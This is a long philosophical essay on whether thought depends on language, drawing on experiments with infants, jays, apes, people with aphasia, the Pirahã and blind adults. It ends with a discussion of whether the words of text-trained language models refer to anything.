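In the 1930s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported that babies under about eight months stop reaching for a toy if someone covers it with a cloth, although they could easily pull the cloth away. He concluded that they do not yet have object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) used a method that did not depend on reaching. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box in its path. The screen hid the box as it rose, then either stopped where the box should have blocked it or continued through the full swing, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although that movement had already bored them. They seemed to expect the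 hidden box to stop the screen.

In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the test without boring the infants first. These infants also looked longer at the full swing, but the preference was just as strong when no box was in the way. A liking for more movement might explain this result, but it does not explain some others. Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts (1986) showed five-month-olds an object on one side, switched off the lights, and found that the infants reached more often towards that side in the dark. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall, or one that seemed to hang in the air. When the infants got hold of the toys, they tended to bang the first kind and drop the second. Davidson would deny that they were surprised, because he thought surprise required a belief about a belief. He would then have to explain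 why their actions matched what they had seen each toy do.

Spelke and Susan Hespos also tested whether infants make a distinction that their parents' language doesn't mark. Korean speakers use the verb *kkita* for putting a ring on a finger or a cylinder into a container that grips it, and other verbs when the fit is loose. English speakers say "on" or "in" whether the fit is tight or loose. If Saussure was right that nothing is distinct before language, infants in English-speaking homes should have no reason to separate the two. In the experiments, published in *Conceptual precursors to language* (2004), five-month-olds watched cylinders going into tight or loose containers until they were bored, and then saw objects that fitted together differently. According to LINGUIST List's *Which comes first, language or thought?*, the change held the infants' attention, but American college students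 didn't notice it. Spelke thinks that the idea comes before the words, and that people stop expressing such distinctions if their language doesn't mark them, according to the Harvard Gazette (2004).

The infants' distinction differs slightly from the meaning of the Korean word. *Why loose rings can be tight* reports that Korean-speaking adults, and children from three to six, choose a tight-fit term partly because of what they know about the objects. Rings usually fit fingers tightly, so speakers tend to use the term for rings. They rely on this knowledge more as they get older. So infants may start with a visual boundary, while Korean speakers learn where and how to apply it.

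Sellars could reply that infants respond reliably to a difference without being aware of it *as* a difference in fit, as a thermometer responds to temperature. We could test this, because an infant who takes a fit to be tight should expect, for example, that lifting the cylinder will also lift the container. Hespos and Spelke connect the distinction with what infants understand about how objects move one another. A defender of Sellars might answer that such expectations are only further habits, and that awareness requires being able to give a reason. No experiment on infants could count against that answer, but it turns the claim into one about giving reasons, which nobody thought infants could do.

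### Worms that go bad

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts and wax worms (moth larvae) in different parts of sand-filled trays. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but one group had learned that worms go bad within a few days. These birds hid one food, hid the other 120 hours later, and could search for both four hours after that. They mostly looked for worms first if they had hidden them four hours earlier, but for peanuts if they had hidden the worms 124 hours earlier. The researchers had removed the food and changed the sand, so the jays couldn't have been following a smell. A second group, whose old worms the researchers always replaced with fresh ones, looked for worms after either interval, which suggests that the first group had not simply forgotten where the old worms were.

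In an experiment by Clayton, K. S. Yu and Dickinson (2003), jays hid food and then learned from other items that the perishable kind went bad sooner than they had previously found. They then changed where they searched for the food already hidden. The birds combined an old memory with new information, which is at least close to drawing an inference. This makes it less plausible that a jay has no idea of the past and just follows a rule such as "dig for worms while the memory of hiding them is strong". It doesn't follow that a jay can think about last Tuesday. But a jay that digs for worms where there are none has made a mistake about something it can't perceive.

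### Asking for what is not there

Liszkowski, Schäfer and colleagues (2009), in *Prelinguistic Infants, but Not Chimpanzees, Communicate About Absent Entities*, tested whether 32 infants aged 12 months and 16 adult chimpanzees could refer to a missing thing without words. Each subject watched a woman repeatedly put desirable items (toys for the infants, food for the chimpanzees) on one platform and dull ones, such as paper towels, on another. Then she either hid a desirable item under its platform or left the platform empty.

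When the experimenter had hidden an item, 10 of 16 infants and 9 of 16 chimpanzees pointed to the hiding place. When the platform was empty, 9 of 16 infants still pointed to it, but only three chimpanzees did. Those three pointed late, after several attempts at other places, as if they were trying anything to get food. The researchers concluded that referring to absent things depends on social abilities that infants have before language and chimpanzees lack.

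Lyn, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Apes Communicate about Absent and Displaced Objects*, objected that the food had never been absent, because it was in a container under the table at the woman's feet. The chimpanzees had pointed towards the middle an average of 9.2 times, against 2.0 times in the other condition, and may have been pointing at the food. The earlier researchers had also chosen infants who already pointed, but had not chosen chimpanzees this way. Lyn's team tested nine chimpanzees and four bonobos that did point, and had an assistant carry the food out of the area and shut the door. Nine of the 13 apes pointed at least once to the empty container without first pointing elsewhere.

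Neither experiment shows that the pointer wanted a particular thing, because a pointer who just wanted something would have made the same gesture. To tell these requests apart, Bohn, Call and Tomasello (2015), in *Communication about absent entities in great apes and human infants*, gave 36 apes a choice between two plates. In some sessions one plate held grapes and the other held a food the apes liked less, such as carrot. In others both plates held the same food. When one plate ran out, an ape could take the food left on the other or point to the empty plate to ask for more.

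In the first experiment, only 16 of the apes' 337 points were to an empty plate. Fourteen of these came in the sessions with different foods, and 13 of those 14 were to the plate that had held the better food. Forty infants played a similar game with colourful balls and plain wooden cubes. They also pointed to an empty plate more often when the two plates had held different things (14 times, against six). The apes and infants who waited until both plates were empty showed no preference for the plate that had held the better items. So some apes and some infants asked for a specific absent thing, but many did not.

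Other evidence suggests that apes pay less attention than infants to whether anyone will understand them. *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies* reports that apes preferred to gesture near the food even where the experimenter would not see them. But apes may also fail at communication tasks because they aren't paying attention. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) found that nine chimpanzees could use a person's pointing to find hidden food only if they also heard their names and chimpanzee food calls.

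Davidson would ask what the ape was requesting. Bohn and his colleagues admit that it may not have had grapes in mind, only something better than what it could see. An experiment from 1928 suggests how to find out. Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. A monkey that lifted the cup often left the lettuce and kept searching, so it expected something better than lettuce. If someone replaced the banana with a food the monkey liked just as much, and the monkey still searched, it would seem to have expected a banana in particular. This test would answer part of Davidson's question without requiring the monkey to know that bananas grow on plants.

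### Pretend juice and hidden people

A creature that imagines something has to represent what it knows is not there. Anecdotes of apes pretending go back many decades. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes Viki, a chimpanzee who at 18 months pulled an imaginary toy around by a rope and acted as if it had caught on the furniture. Bastos and Krupenye (2026) ran a controlled test, reported in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*. According to Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, an experimenter pretended to fill two empty cups from an empty jug, pretended to pour one out again, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose the cup that should still have held pretend juice more often than chance. When the researchers repeated the test with an imaginary grape, he was right in 68.9% of trials, according to Live Science's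 *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. He chose real juice over pretend juice 77.8% of the time, so he did not seem to think the pretend juice was real.

If the usual interpretation is right, the result is a problem for Hutto and Myin. They could say that a jay is directed at worms without representing them as being anywhere, but there was no juice for Kanzi to be directed at. Daniel Povinelli, a biologist quoted by Scientific American, thinks Kanzi may have noticed only which cup the researcher had left alone. The grape version makes this explanation less plausible, but it does not establish what concepts Kanzi was using.

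Another experiment with Kanzi bears on the claim that nobody can think of one particular man without names and other speakers. In Carvajal and Krupenye (2025), *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, two caregivers hid behind two of three barriers, and Kanzi then saw a photograph of one of them. He pointed to the correct barrier in 35 of 60 trials, where about 20 would be expected from guessing. After the researchers moved the barriers with the people still behind them, he was right in 33 of 60. Most of his errors were to the other person's barrier, so he was better at knowing where somebody was than who it was. In the trials where he chose an occupied barrier, he was right in 35 of 53 and 33 of 51 respectively, only modestly better than the half expected from guessing.

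Kanzi is a poor example of a mind without language, because he used a keyboard of symbols and responded to spoken English. The researchers also spoke to him during both experiments. A defender of Sellars can say that Kanzi succeeded because he had picked up part of a language. The obvious test is to try apes with no language training, but it's hard to run. Four other bonobos started training for the hiding game. Two never began pointing at people they could see, and the other two made little progress in pointing at the right person. Kanzi died in 2025, so no one can test him again.

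### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Davidson held that an animal without the concept of belief cannot be surprised. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested how chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary respond when they find out they were wrong. Food was in one of several boxes. A chimpanzee got a clue and chose a box, then got a second clue that favoured a different one. The animals usually switched if the second clue was stronger and kept their first choice if it was weaker.

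In further tests the researchers undermined the first clue. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes chimpanzees that heard something rattle in a box and chose that box, expecting an apple. When the experimenter took out a stone, they switched to a box that had seemed less promising. The University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* describes another version, in which the food the chimpanzees had seen in the box turned out to be a picture.

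These chimpanzees treated the rattle as evidence of an apple and stopped doing so once the stone explained it, which is more than just abandoning a box that had disappointed them. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, thinks this is very hard to explain unless the chimpanzees reflect on what they know. Krupenye, who did not take part, leaves open what such reflection would involve, and suggests that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures.

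The result is a problem for Davidson on either reading. If the chimpanzees can drop a belief when its evidence fails without thinking about beliefs, then a useful kind of surprise does not require the concept of belief. If they do think about their beliefs, they have the concept without a language. Davidson could accept the first reading and say that the chimpanzee had no belief, only a tendency to choose one box, which was then replaced by a tendency to choose another. But he would then need a reason, other than its lack of language, not to call the first tendency a mistake.

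The evidence from chimpanzees and jays makes the strong dependence claim, that all thought needs language, very hard to defend. It is weaker evidence against the claim that only speakers can justify their beliefs to one another. Hanna Schleihauf, who led the chimpanzee study, suggests that this ability sets people apart, because "we give and ask for reasons", a view Brandom would have little reason to reject.

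### Arithmetic without grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language that usually follows damage to the left side of the brain. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with large injuries there and very severe problems with grammar. The men could not reliably tell who had killed whom in a sentence such as "The lion killed the man". But they could solve subtraction and division problems in which the order of the numbers mattered, and work out expressions with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). One of them had previously passed tests of causal reasoning and tests in which he had to work out what someone with a false belief would think.

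Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) used evidence from people with aphasia and from brain imaging to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication. In the imaging experiments, researchers first find each person's language areas by comparing brain activity during reading of sentences and of lists of made-up words. The person then does arithmetic, logic puzzles or memory tasks in the scanner. The areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all to these tasks. Fedorenko and her colleagues also point out that languages seem to suit communication, for example because frequent words tend to be short.

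A follower of Chomsky can reply that the grammar people use in thinking lies deeper than the system these experiments identify, which may mostly convert thoughts into words and back. If so, the men with aphasia may have lost only their access to speech. This reply would not help Sellars or Davidson, who were talking about languages that people learn from one another. A hidden grammar that survives severe aphasia is more like Fodor's language of thought.

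A better reply for Sellars and Davidson is that the three men had spoken normally for years before their injuries, had learned arithmetic at school from people who corrected them, and still used written numerals. People could keep the thoughts they acquired through language even after losing it. The evidence weakens the claim that people need working grammar to think, but it does not show that anyone could acquire the same thoughts without language.

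Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that the first generation of signers, who had grown up with little language, still had few signs for thinking and knowing as adults. They were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, but improved over the next two years as they learned such signs. So language may help people understand false belief, which is a weaker version of Davidson's claim. The stronger version, that these adults had no beliefs until they understood false belief, is hard to accept.

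Another experiment suggests that words help adults with some kinds of thinking. Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman (2013) gave 12 people with aphasia and 12 people without it sets of 20 pictures, and asked them to pick out everything of a certain kind. The people with aphasia did about as well as the others with kinds whose members share many features, such as farm animals. They did worse with kinds whose members share only one, such as things that are green, and the difference was larger for those who had more trouble with naming. This gives Sellars some support. Picking out green things among frogs, limes and bottles means attending to one feature and ignoring the rest, and a word apparently helps people to do that. But the people with aphasia could still see which things were green, even though they did worse at the task without reliable names for things.

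### Words for numbers

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon (2004) asked a handful of Pirahã adults to lay out as many batteries as he had laid out nuts. They were accurate up to two or three and increasingly approximate after that. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) asked 14 adults to match spools of thread with the same number of balloons. People matched up to ten spools almost perfectly when the spools stood in a row in view. When the experimenter hid the spools or dropped them one at a time into a container, people made more mistakes as the numbers rose.

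On this evidence, the Pirahã understand what it means for two groups to match exactly, but cannot keep track of an exact number once the objects are out of view. Fodor could say that number words merely help people remember amounts they could already think about. Frank and colleagues (2012) found that English speakers in Boston made similar errors when a verbal task prevented them from counting. But Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) tested Pirahã in another village who had trouble even with the visible rows. Everett and Madora suspected that the people in the earlier study had done better because someone had tried to teach them number words.

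The Pirahã may have trouble matching larger groups because they have little use for exact numbers. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested this explanation with four deaf adults in Nicaragua who lived among people who count and use money. These adults used their own gestures and had never learned a conventional language. They too could not reliably match groups of more than three. This evidence supports the defenders of language. Number words, or something that does the same job, seem to be necessary for ordinary thoughts about exactly seven things. The same may well be true of Nadia's thought that Tomas is twenty minutes late.

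### Words for colours

Colours are the best test of the claim that people need words to divide up a continuous range. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* notes that speakers of Berinmo, in Papua New Guinea, have one word, *nol*, for what English speakers call green and blue. Debi Roberson and colleagues (2000) found that Berinmo speakers remembered colours better when the choices had different names in Berinmo. English speakers had the same advantage when choosing between green and blue.

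Jonathan Winawer and colleagues (2007) measured speed instead of memory. Russian speakers have to call a light blue *goluboy* and a dark blue *siniy*. The researchers showed three blue squares to about 25 speakers each of Russian and English, and asked which of the lower two matched the one above. Russian speakers answered faster when the wrong square belonged to the other Russian category, but English speakers did not. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to silently rehearse a string of digits, which suggests that they had been using the words during the task. They could still tell the shades apart while rehearsing the digits.

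These experiments support a modest version of Whorf's claim. Words make some differences quicker to notice and easier to remember, but people see the differences without them. There is less support for Saussure's claim that nothing is distinct before language. Alice Skelton and colleagues (2017) showed infants of four to six months one colour repeatedly and then a new one. The infants treated some changes of hue as new and others as more of the same, dividing the colours into roughly five groups: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Languages can ignore these divisions, as Berinmo does, but the infants distinguished some colours before they had words for them. A defender of Sellars can again say that the infants only respond to the boundary, and we would again have to test whether they use it to predict anything.

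### Colour without sight

People born blind learn colour words without ever seeing colour. Locke thought that they could not understand colour, and on Russell's account they could never be acquainted with red. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott reports a study by Judy Kim and colleagues (2021), who asked blind and sighted adults to name a common colour for various things, and to say how likely it was that two things of the same kind would be the same colour. Sighted participants agreed with one another more on the first question, but the groups did not differ on the second. Both said that two strawberries or two fire engines were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers, and they gave similar reasons, such as the nature of the plant or people's need to see the vehicle.

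Some blind participants got a colour wrong but explained it sensibly. Most sighted people said that polar bears are white to hide in the snow, while some blind people said that they are black to absorb heat. Polar bears' fur isn't black, but the answer shows the kind of reasoning that Brandom's parrot lacks. The blind participants also made similar judgements about invented objects, which no one could have described to them, so they weren't simply repeating what they had heard.

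Russell could answer that blind people know colours by description, perhaps as whatever sighted people notice when they tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. This is a reasonable account of how they refer to red, but by giving it he would concede that someone can have detailed and mostly correct thoughts about a colour without being acquainted with it. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can say that a sighted person's thought of red has further content, but they would need to name a judgement that depends on that content, other than one about what red looks like.

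Sellars and Brandom would almost expect this result. A blind woman can infer from "It's red" to "It's coloured" and rely on sighted people for reports, as Nadia relies on Inès for the time in Lisbon. But the blind participants also had touch, hearing and a lifetime of handling strawberries and trousers. Trott warns against treating them as comparable to language models, and Kim and her colleagues think that people fit what they hear about colours into theories of what causes colours. The participants' success shows that someone can understand colour words without seeing colours, but not whether anyone could understand them without perceiving anything.

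## Whether the words of a text-trained system refer to anything

The blind people in Kim's study could not see the colour of strawberries, but they had handled them. A text-only language model has never touched, tasted or seen anything. If it writes that strawberries are red, does its word "strawberries" refer to the fruit, as the same word would if Nadia had written it? This question is about public words, not the model's internal workings. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, introduce it with an example adapted from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Some ants crawl through sand and happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. His message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano.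 But it is still about Peano, whereas the ants' trail isn't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's sentences are more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes back answers so good that everyone outside thinks he speaks Chinese. Searle argued that the man understands nothing he writes, and that a computer running a program doesn't either, since it does no more than he does. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know what any of the shapes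 meant. But his answers might still be meaningful Chinese, since whoever wrote the rulebook presumably knew the language, so Searle's argument about understanding doesn't settle whether the words refer to anything.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the original form of the grounding problem, which asks how the symbols in such a system could mean anything to it. Someone who tried to learn a first language from a dictionary would go from one string of symbols to another and never reach the things the symbols stand for.

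Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It can chat passably about coconuts, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it doesn't know what to say. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and they conclude that nobody could learn this relation from the expressions alone. The example has held up poorly as a prediction of what a system can do with text, since current models readily give advice about bears. But their conclusion about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction, because an octopus that had overheard enough conversations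 about bears could also have given good advice.

### Which bat she meant

The fullest recent case against meaning in models comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. It has two premises:

1. What someone says or writes has a literal meaning only if she has certain intentions and other attitudes when she produces it.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.

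Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally suppose that she is talking about the cricket bat and that what she says is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that she has said something false, because by "bat" she meant the animal. If they are right, what she said depends on her intention rather than on the most sensible interpretation of her words.

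Pronouns raise the same issue. Most people who read "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" assume that Maya was wearing the glasses. They are likely to change their minds if they learn that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can settle who was wearing the glasses. If a model produced these sentences without any such intention, there would be no fact about who was wearing the glasses, so the model would not have said anything.

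Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even when a word is not ambiguous, a speaker's attitudes have to connect it to one particular set of conventions, because any sound or mark could mean anything under some possible convention. In Canada a "boot" is something to wear, but in Britain it can also be the trunk of a car, so Sita's intention has to settle which English she is speaking. She can't make words mean whatever she likes, since she must have some reason to think her listeners will understand. She doesn't need to think about conventions, which a small child could not do. Her intention can be implicit, and on their account it consists in a thought about the animal explaining why she says "bat".

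These examples show that a speaker's intention can determine which of a word's meanings applies. They are less convincing where the surrounding words already settle this. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that even here there is no fact about what "bat" means. In their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer and give it an *ersatz* meaning, which is often useful because it leads them to true beliefs.

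This is hard to accept, partly because people already deal with many sentences that nobody intended at the time they were produced. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "Samuel". No one at the bank is thinking of either man, but each message is for one of them in particular, because of a form he filled in. The paper explains this by the standing intentions of the bank's staff and customers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that explanation and reply that nothing similar lies behind a model's use of "bat". A defender of models would then need to find something that does for the model what Sita's intention does for her.

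### One code for "bat"

One of several reasons Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for their second premise is that the token "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the writer meant an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. So they argue that even if the vector causes the model to write "bat", it can't determine which kind is meant.

This is true only of the vector the model starts with. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that earlier systems such as Word2vec, from 2013, did give each word one fixed vector, so that "bank" had the same vector in texts about rivers and in texts about money. Engineers designed transformers to overcome this. For each word, the model scores how relevant the words around it are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a replacement:

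new vector for "bat" = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here each v comes from the vector of one word in the context, and each w is that word's weight. The words "cave" and "hung" can contribute a good deal to the vector for "bat" in "From the roof of the cave hung a bat", as can "umpire" in "The umpire inspected the bat". The model repeats this through many layers, so by the later ones the two occurrences of "bat" have different vectors. In the exchange about flying mammals, the question comes before the answer, so the word "mammals" can affect the vector for "bat".

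A model as a whole therefore does not have a single code for both senses. It may come close to having one when the text contains no clue, for example if it writes only "A bat is stuck in the window." Perhaps there is no fact about which kind of bat this sentence is about. But that would make a few of the model's sentences indeterminate, not all of them meaningless.

The later vectors also cast doubt on the second premise, because an implicit intention requires so little. If one vector for "bat" leads a model to write about wings and another leads it to write about wickets, then an inner state that distinguishes the senses explains what the model writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper reply is that a set of vectors could be interpreted in endlessly many ways, so two different vectors need not be about animals and sports equipment. Facts about tokens cannot answer this objection, because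 it concerns the content of inner states.

Their other reasons are weaker. They say that a model has no way of knowing that its vectors encode language, because the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans. But the nerves from Nadia's eyes and ears carry much the same kind of electrical pulse, with nothing to mark which are sights and which are sounds, and she still hears words. They also note that a model usually chooses its next token partly at random, to a degree that engineers control with a setting called temperature. It may therefore give incompatible answers to the same question, whereas Sita expresses one belief in different words. This is evidence that the model lacks settled beliefs, but not that its answers lack meaning, since two answers can be incompatible only if each means something. Engineers can also remove the randomness by setting the temperature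 to zero, and it would be odd if that gave the words a meaning they had lacked before.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Harnad, Bender and Koller all suppose that a word can't refer to something unless its user has some contact with the thing, or some ability to pick it out. Russell held a similar view, and thought that people refer to those they have never met by means of descriptions. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980) Kripke argued that names don't work like this, and Mandelkern and Linzen give an example that shows why. Suppose that Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it in a message. The only description he could give of Peano is true of Gödel. If that description determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel, and his message would be true. But the message is false, so something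 other than Luke's beliefs must connect his word with Peano.

Kripke proposed that the connection is historical. People give a thing a name, either in its presence or by describing it, and others pick the name up from them and pass it on. Luke refers to Peano because the writer he read belongs to a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Putnam made a similar point about general words. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she is wrong, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound other than H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. The view that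 content depends partly on such facts outside the thinker is called semantic externalism.

Externalism defeats the simplest form of the sceptical argument. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that the shapes of words don't determine what the words refer to. But training texts also have histories that connect them to Peano and to beech trees, and the connection holds even if the model, like Luke, has no access to it. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* makes a similar objection to Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They require the octopus to be able to match "coconut" with coconuts, but people can refer to things without this ability.

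Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They think its ordinary-looking conversation counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages, such as "Get me out of here!" and the usual mistake about Peano. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our community and refers to Peano. The example shows that someone can refer to things even if they have only ever had contact with text. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model is a member, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and readers may be crediting him with intentions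 for that reason.

Kripke's account also bears on the older dispute about whether objects or words come first. It allows Luke to think about Peano solely because he has learned the name, which Russell's principle rules out. But every chain of speakers starts with someone who could single the thing out before it had that name, as Peano's parents could when they saw their baby. Wittgenstein would add that they needed to know what naming a baby was.

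### Joining the chain without intending to

Kripke said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain that leads back to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention to conform to others' usage, such as a child might have, would be enough, and they leave open whether models can have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models cannot, and that even if they could, a general intention to conform would not settle which sense of "bat" is meant.

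In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the purpose of Kripke's condition is to exclude cases like the aardvark. People are free to continue a practice or depart from it, so their intentions matter. A model isn't free in this way, and its designers built it to keep using words as people use them in the training texts. Its design therefore secures the continuity that intentions secure for people. Koch also thinks that people need the intention only when they learn a name. After that, it is enough that they don't intend something different. This seems right, because Nadia doesn't decide again whom "Tomas" stands for every time she complains about him.

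*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training is not a link in any such chain. Training treats people's writing purely as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in Kant's books without coming to share his subject matter. The paper still concludes that ChatGPT's answers can be true or false, because its designers meant to build something that gives true answers. A thermostat's display can likewise give the true temperature although the thermostat intends nothing. Part of the paper's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which adds little because such an account mostly repeats what people have published. The comparison with counting is also unfair to Koch. The number of "and"s might have been the same if Kant had written about another subject, whereas what a model writes after "Kant" depends heavily on what people have written about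 him.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a difficulty for anyone who appeals to designers to explain why a model's words refer. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds an identical model to measure how probable sentences are, for use in other software. It would be strange if only the chatbot's sentences had meaning. This counts strongly against the view that the words refer because the designers wanted true answers. It counts less against Koch's view, because both teams built their models to match how people use words.

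Another way to avoid the problem is to drop the requirement of an intention. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Jessica Pepp holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference, and supports this with cases of involuntary reference and with children's use of language. If Nadia mutters "Tomas" in her sleep, for example, she has probably not formed any intention, but she has still said his name. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes between the meaning words get from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them and the meaning they get by belonging to a language. Human speech has both kinds, while a model's text has only the second. This would explain why the example of the red glasses is so persuasive. English leaves the speaker to determine who "she" is, although it does determine that "strawberries" refers to strawberries.

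On Pepp's view, a parrot that has learned "Tomas is late" from Nadia presumably also utters Tomas's name. This is less implausible than it sounds, because a parrot can repeat a sentence about Tomas, as a recording can, even though Brandom was right that it makes no claim. The ants cannot do this, because nobody's use of the name influenced where they walked.

Names that many people share are harder. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a proposal by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that a system's word refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. For "Muhammad" that source might be the boxer Muhammad Ali, so a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to the proposal, but a supporter of causal chains can reply that the name in that message came from the customer's own records, as "Samuel"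 did at the bank, and that its reference depends on this history rather than on which Muhammad has been written about most.

Grindrod thinks that much of the debate has used the wrong theories, ones that explain how mental states get their content rather than how words do. A model might fail the conditions set by the first kind of theory but meet those set by the second. He applies Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Tomas's friends, who know him and use his name, are producers. Someone who has only heard Inès mention him is a consumer, and depends on the producers for what the name refers to. On this account, a model can use names meaningfully as a consumer but can never be a producer. Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory of functions to words. Emma Borg reaches a similar position on different grounds. Millière and Buckner report her view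 that a model's words have their usual content because it defers to the community, although the model lacks the original intentionality that conscious understanding would need.

### Copies and new sentences

A model's sentences might mean nothing even if each of its words refers to something. Lederman and Mahowald discuss this in connection with *bibliotechnism*, their name for the idea that a language model, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written without having thoughts of its own. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare. But unlike the photocopier, models write sentences that nobody has written before.

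Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that draws single words at random from its texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole would mean nothing, because the order of the words would be a fluke. They then consider a program that takes this sentence from a book and swaps in another name. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is new and false, but it has a meaning because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Keeping the grammar is not enough to make a sentence meaningful, since swaps can also produce "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They therefore suggest that a model's sentences have meaning because its training makes it sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always write intelligible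 text, and one trained on gibberish would surely write gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If people had written the same texts in English*, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same sentences. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The natural conclusion is that the copy would mean what the page means in English*, and that a model trained on English* would write English*. We should expect this given Twin Earth, where internally identical speakers mean different things by the same word.

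They have a better point about authors. A photocopy preserves what someone meant by a whole text, but nobody meant the new sentence that a model writes. Lederman and Mahowald can answer that the words keep their references and that their arrangement follows patterns people use to say things. This answer works well for strawberries and Shakespeare, but not for the woman in the red glasses, because the history of the word "she" doesn't determine who was wearing them.

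### A name nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism faces a harder problem with new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them under that name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training texts had called him that, so the name cannot have inherited this reference from those texts. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it, so that the things named are new too. They had not established that models could do this reliably, but they expected success.

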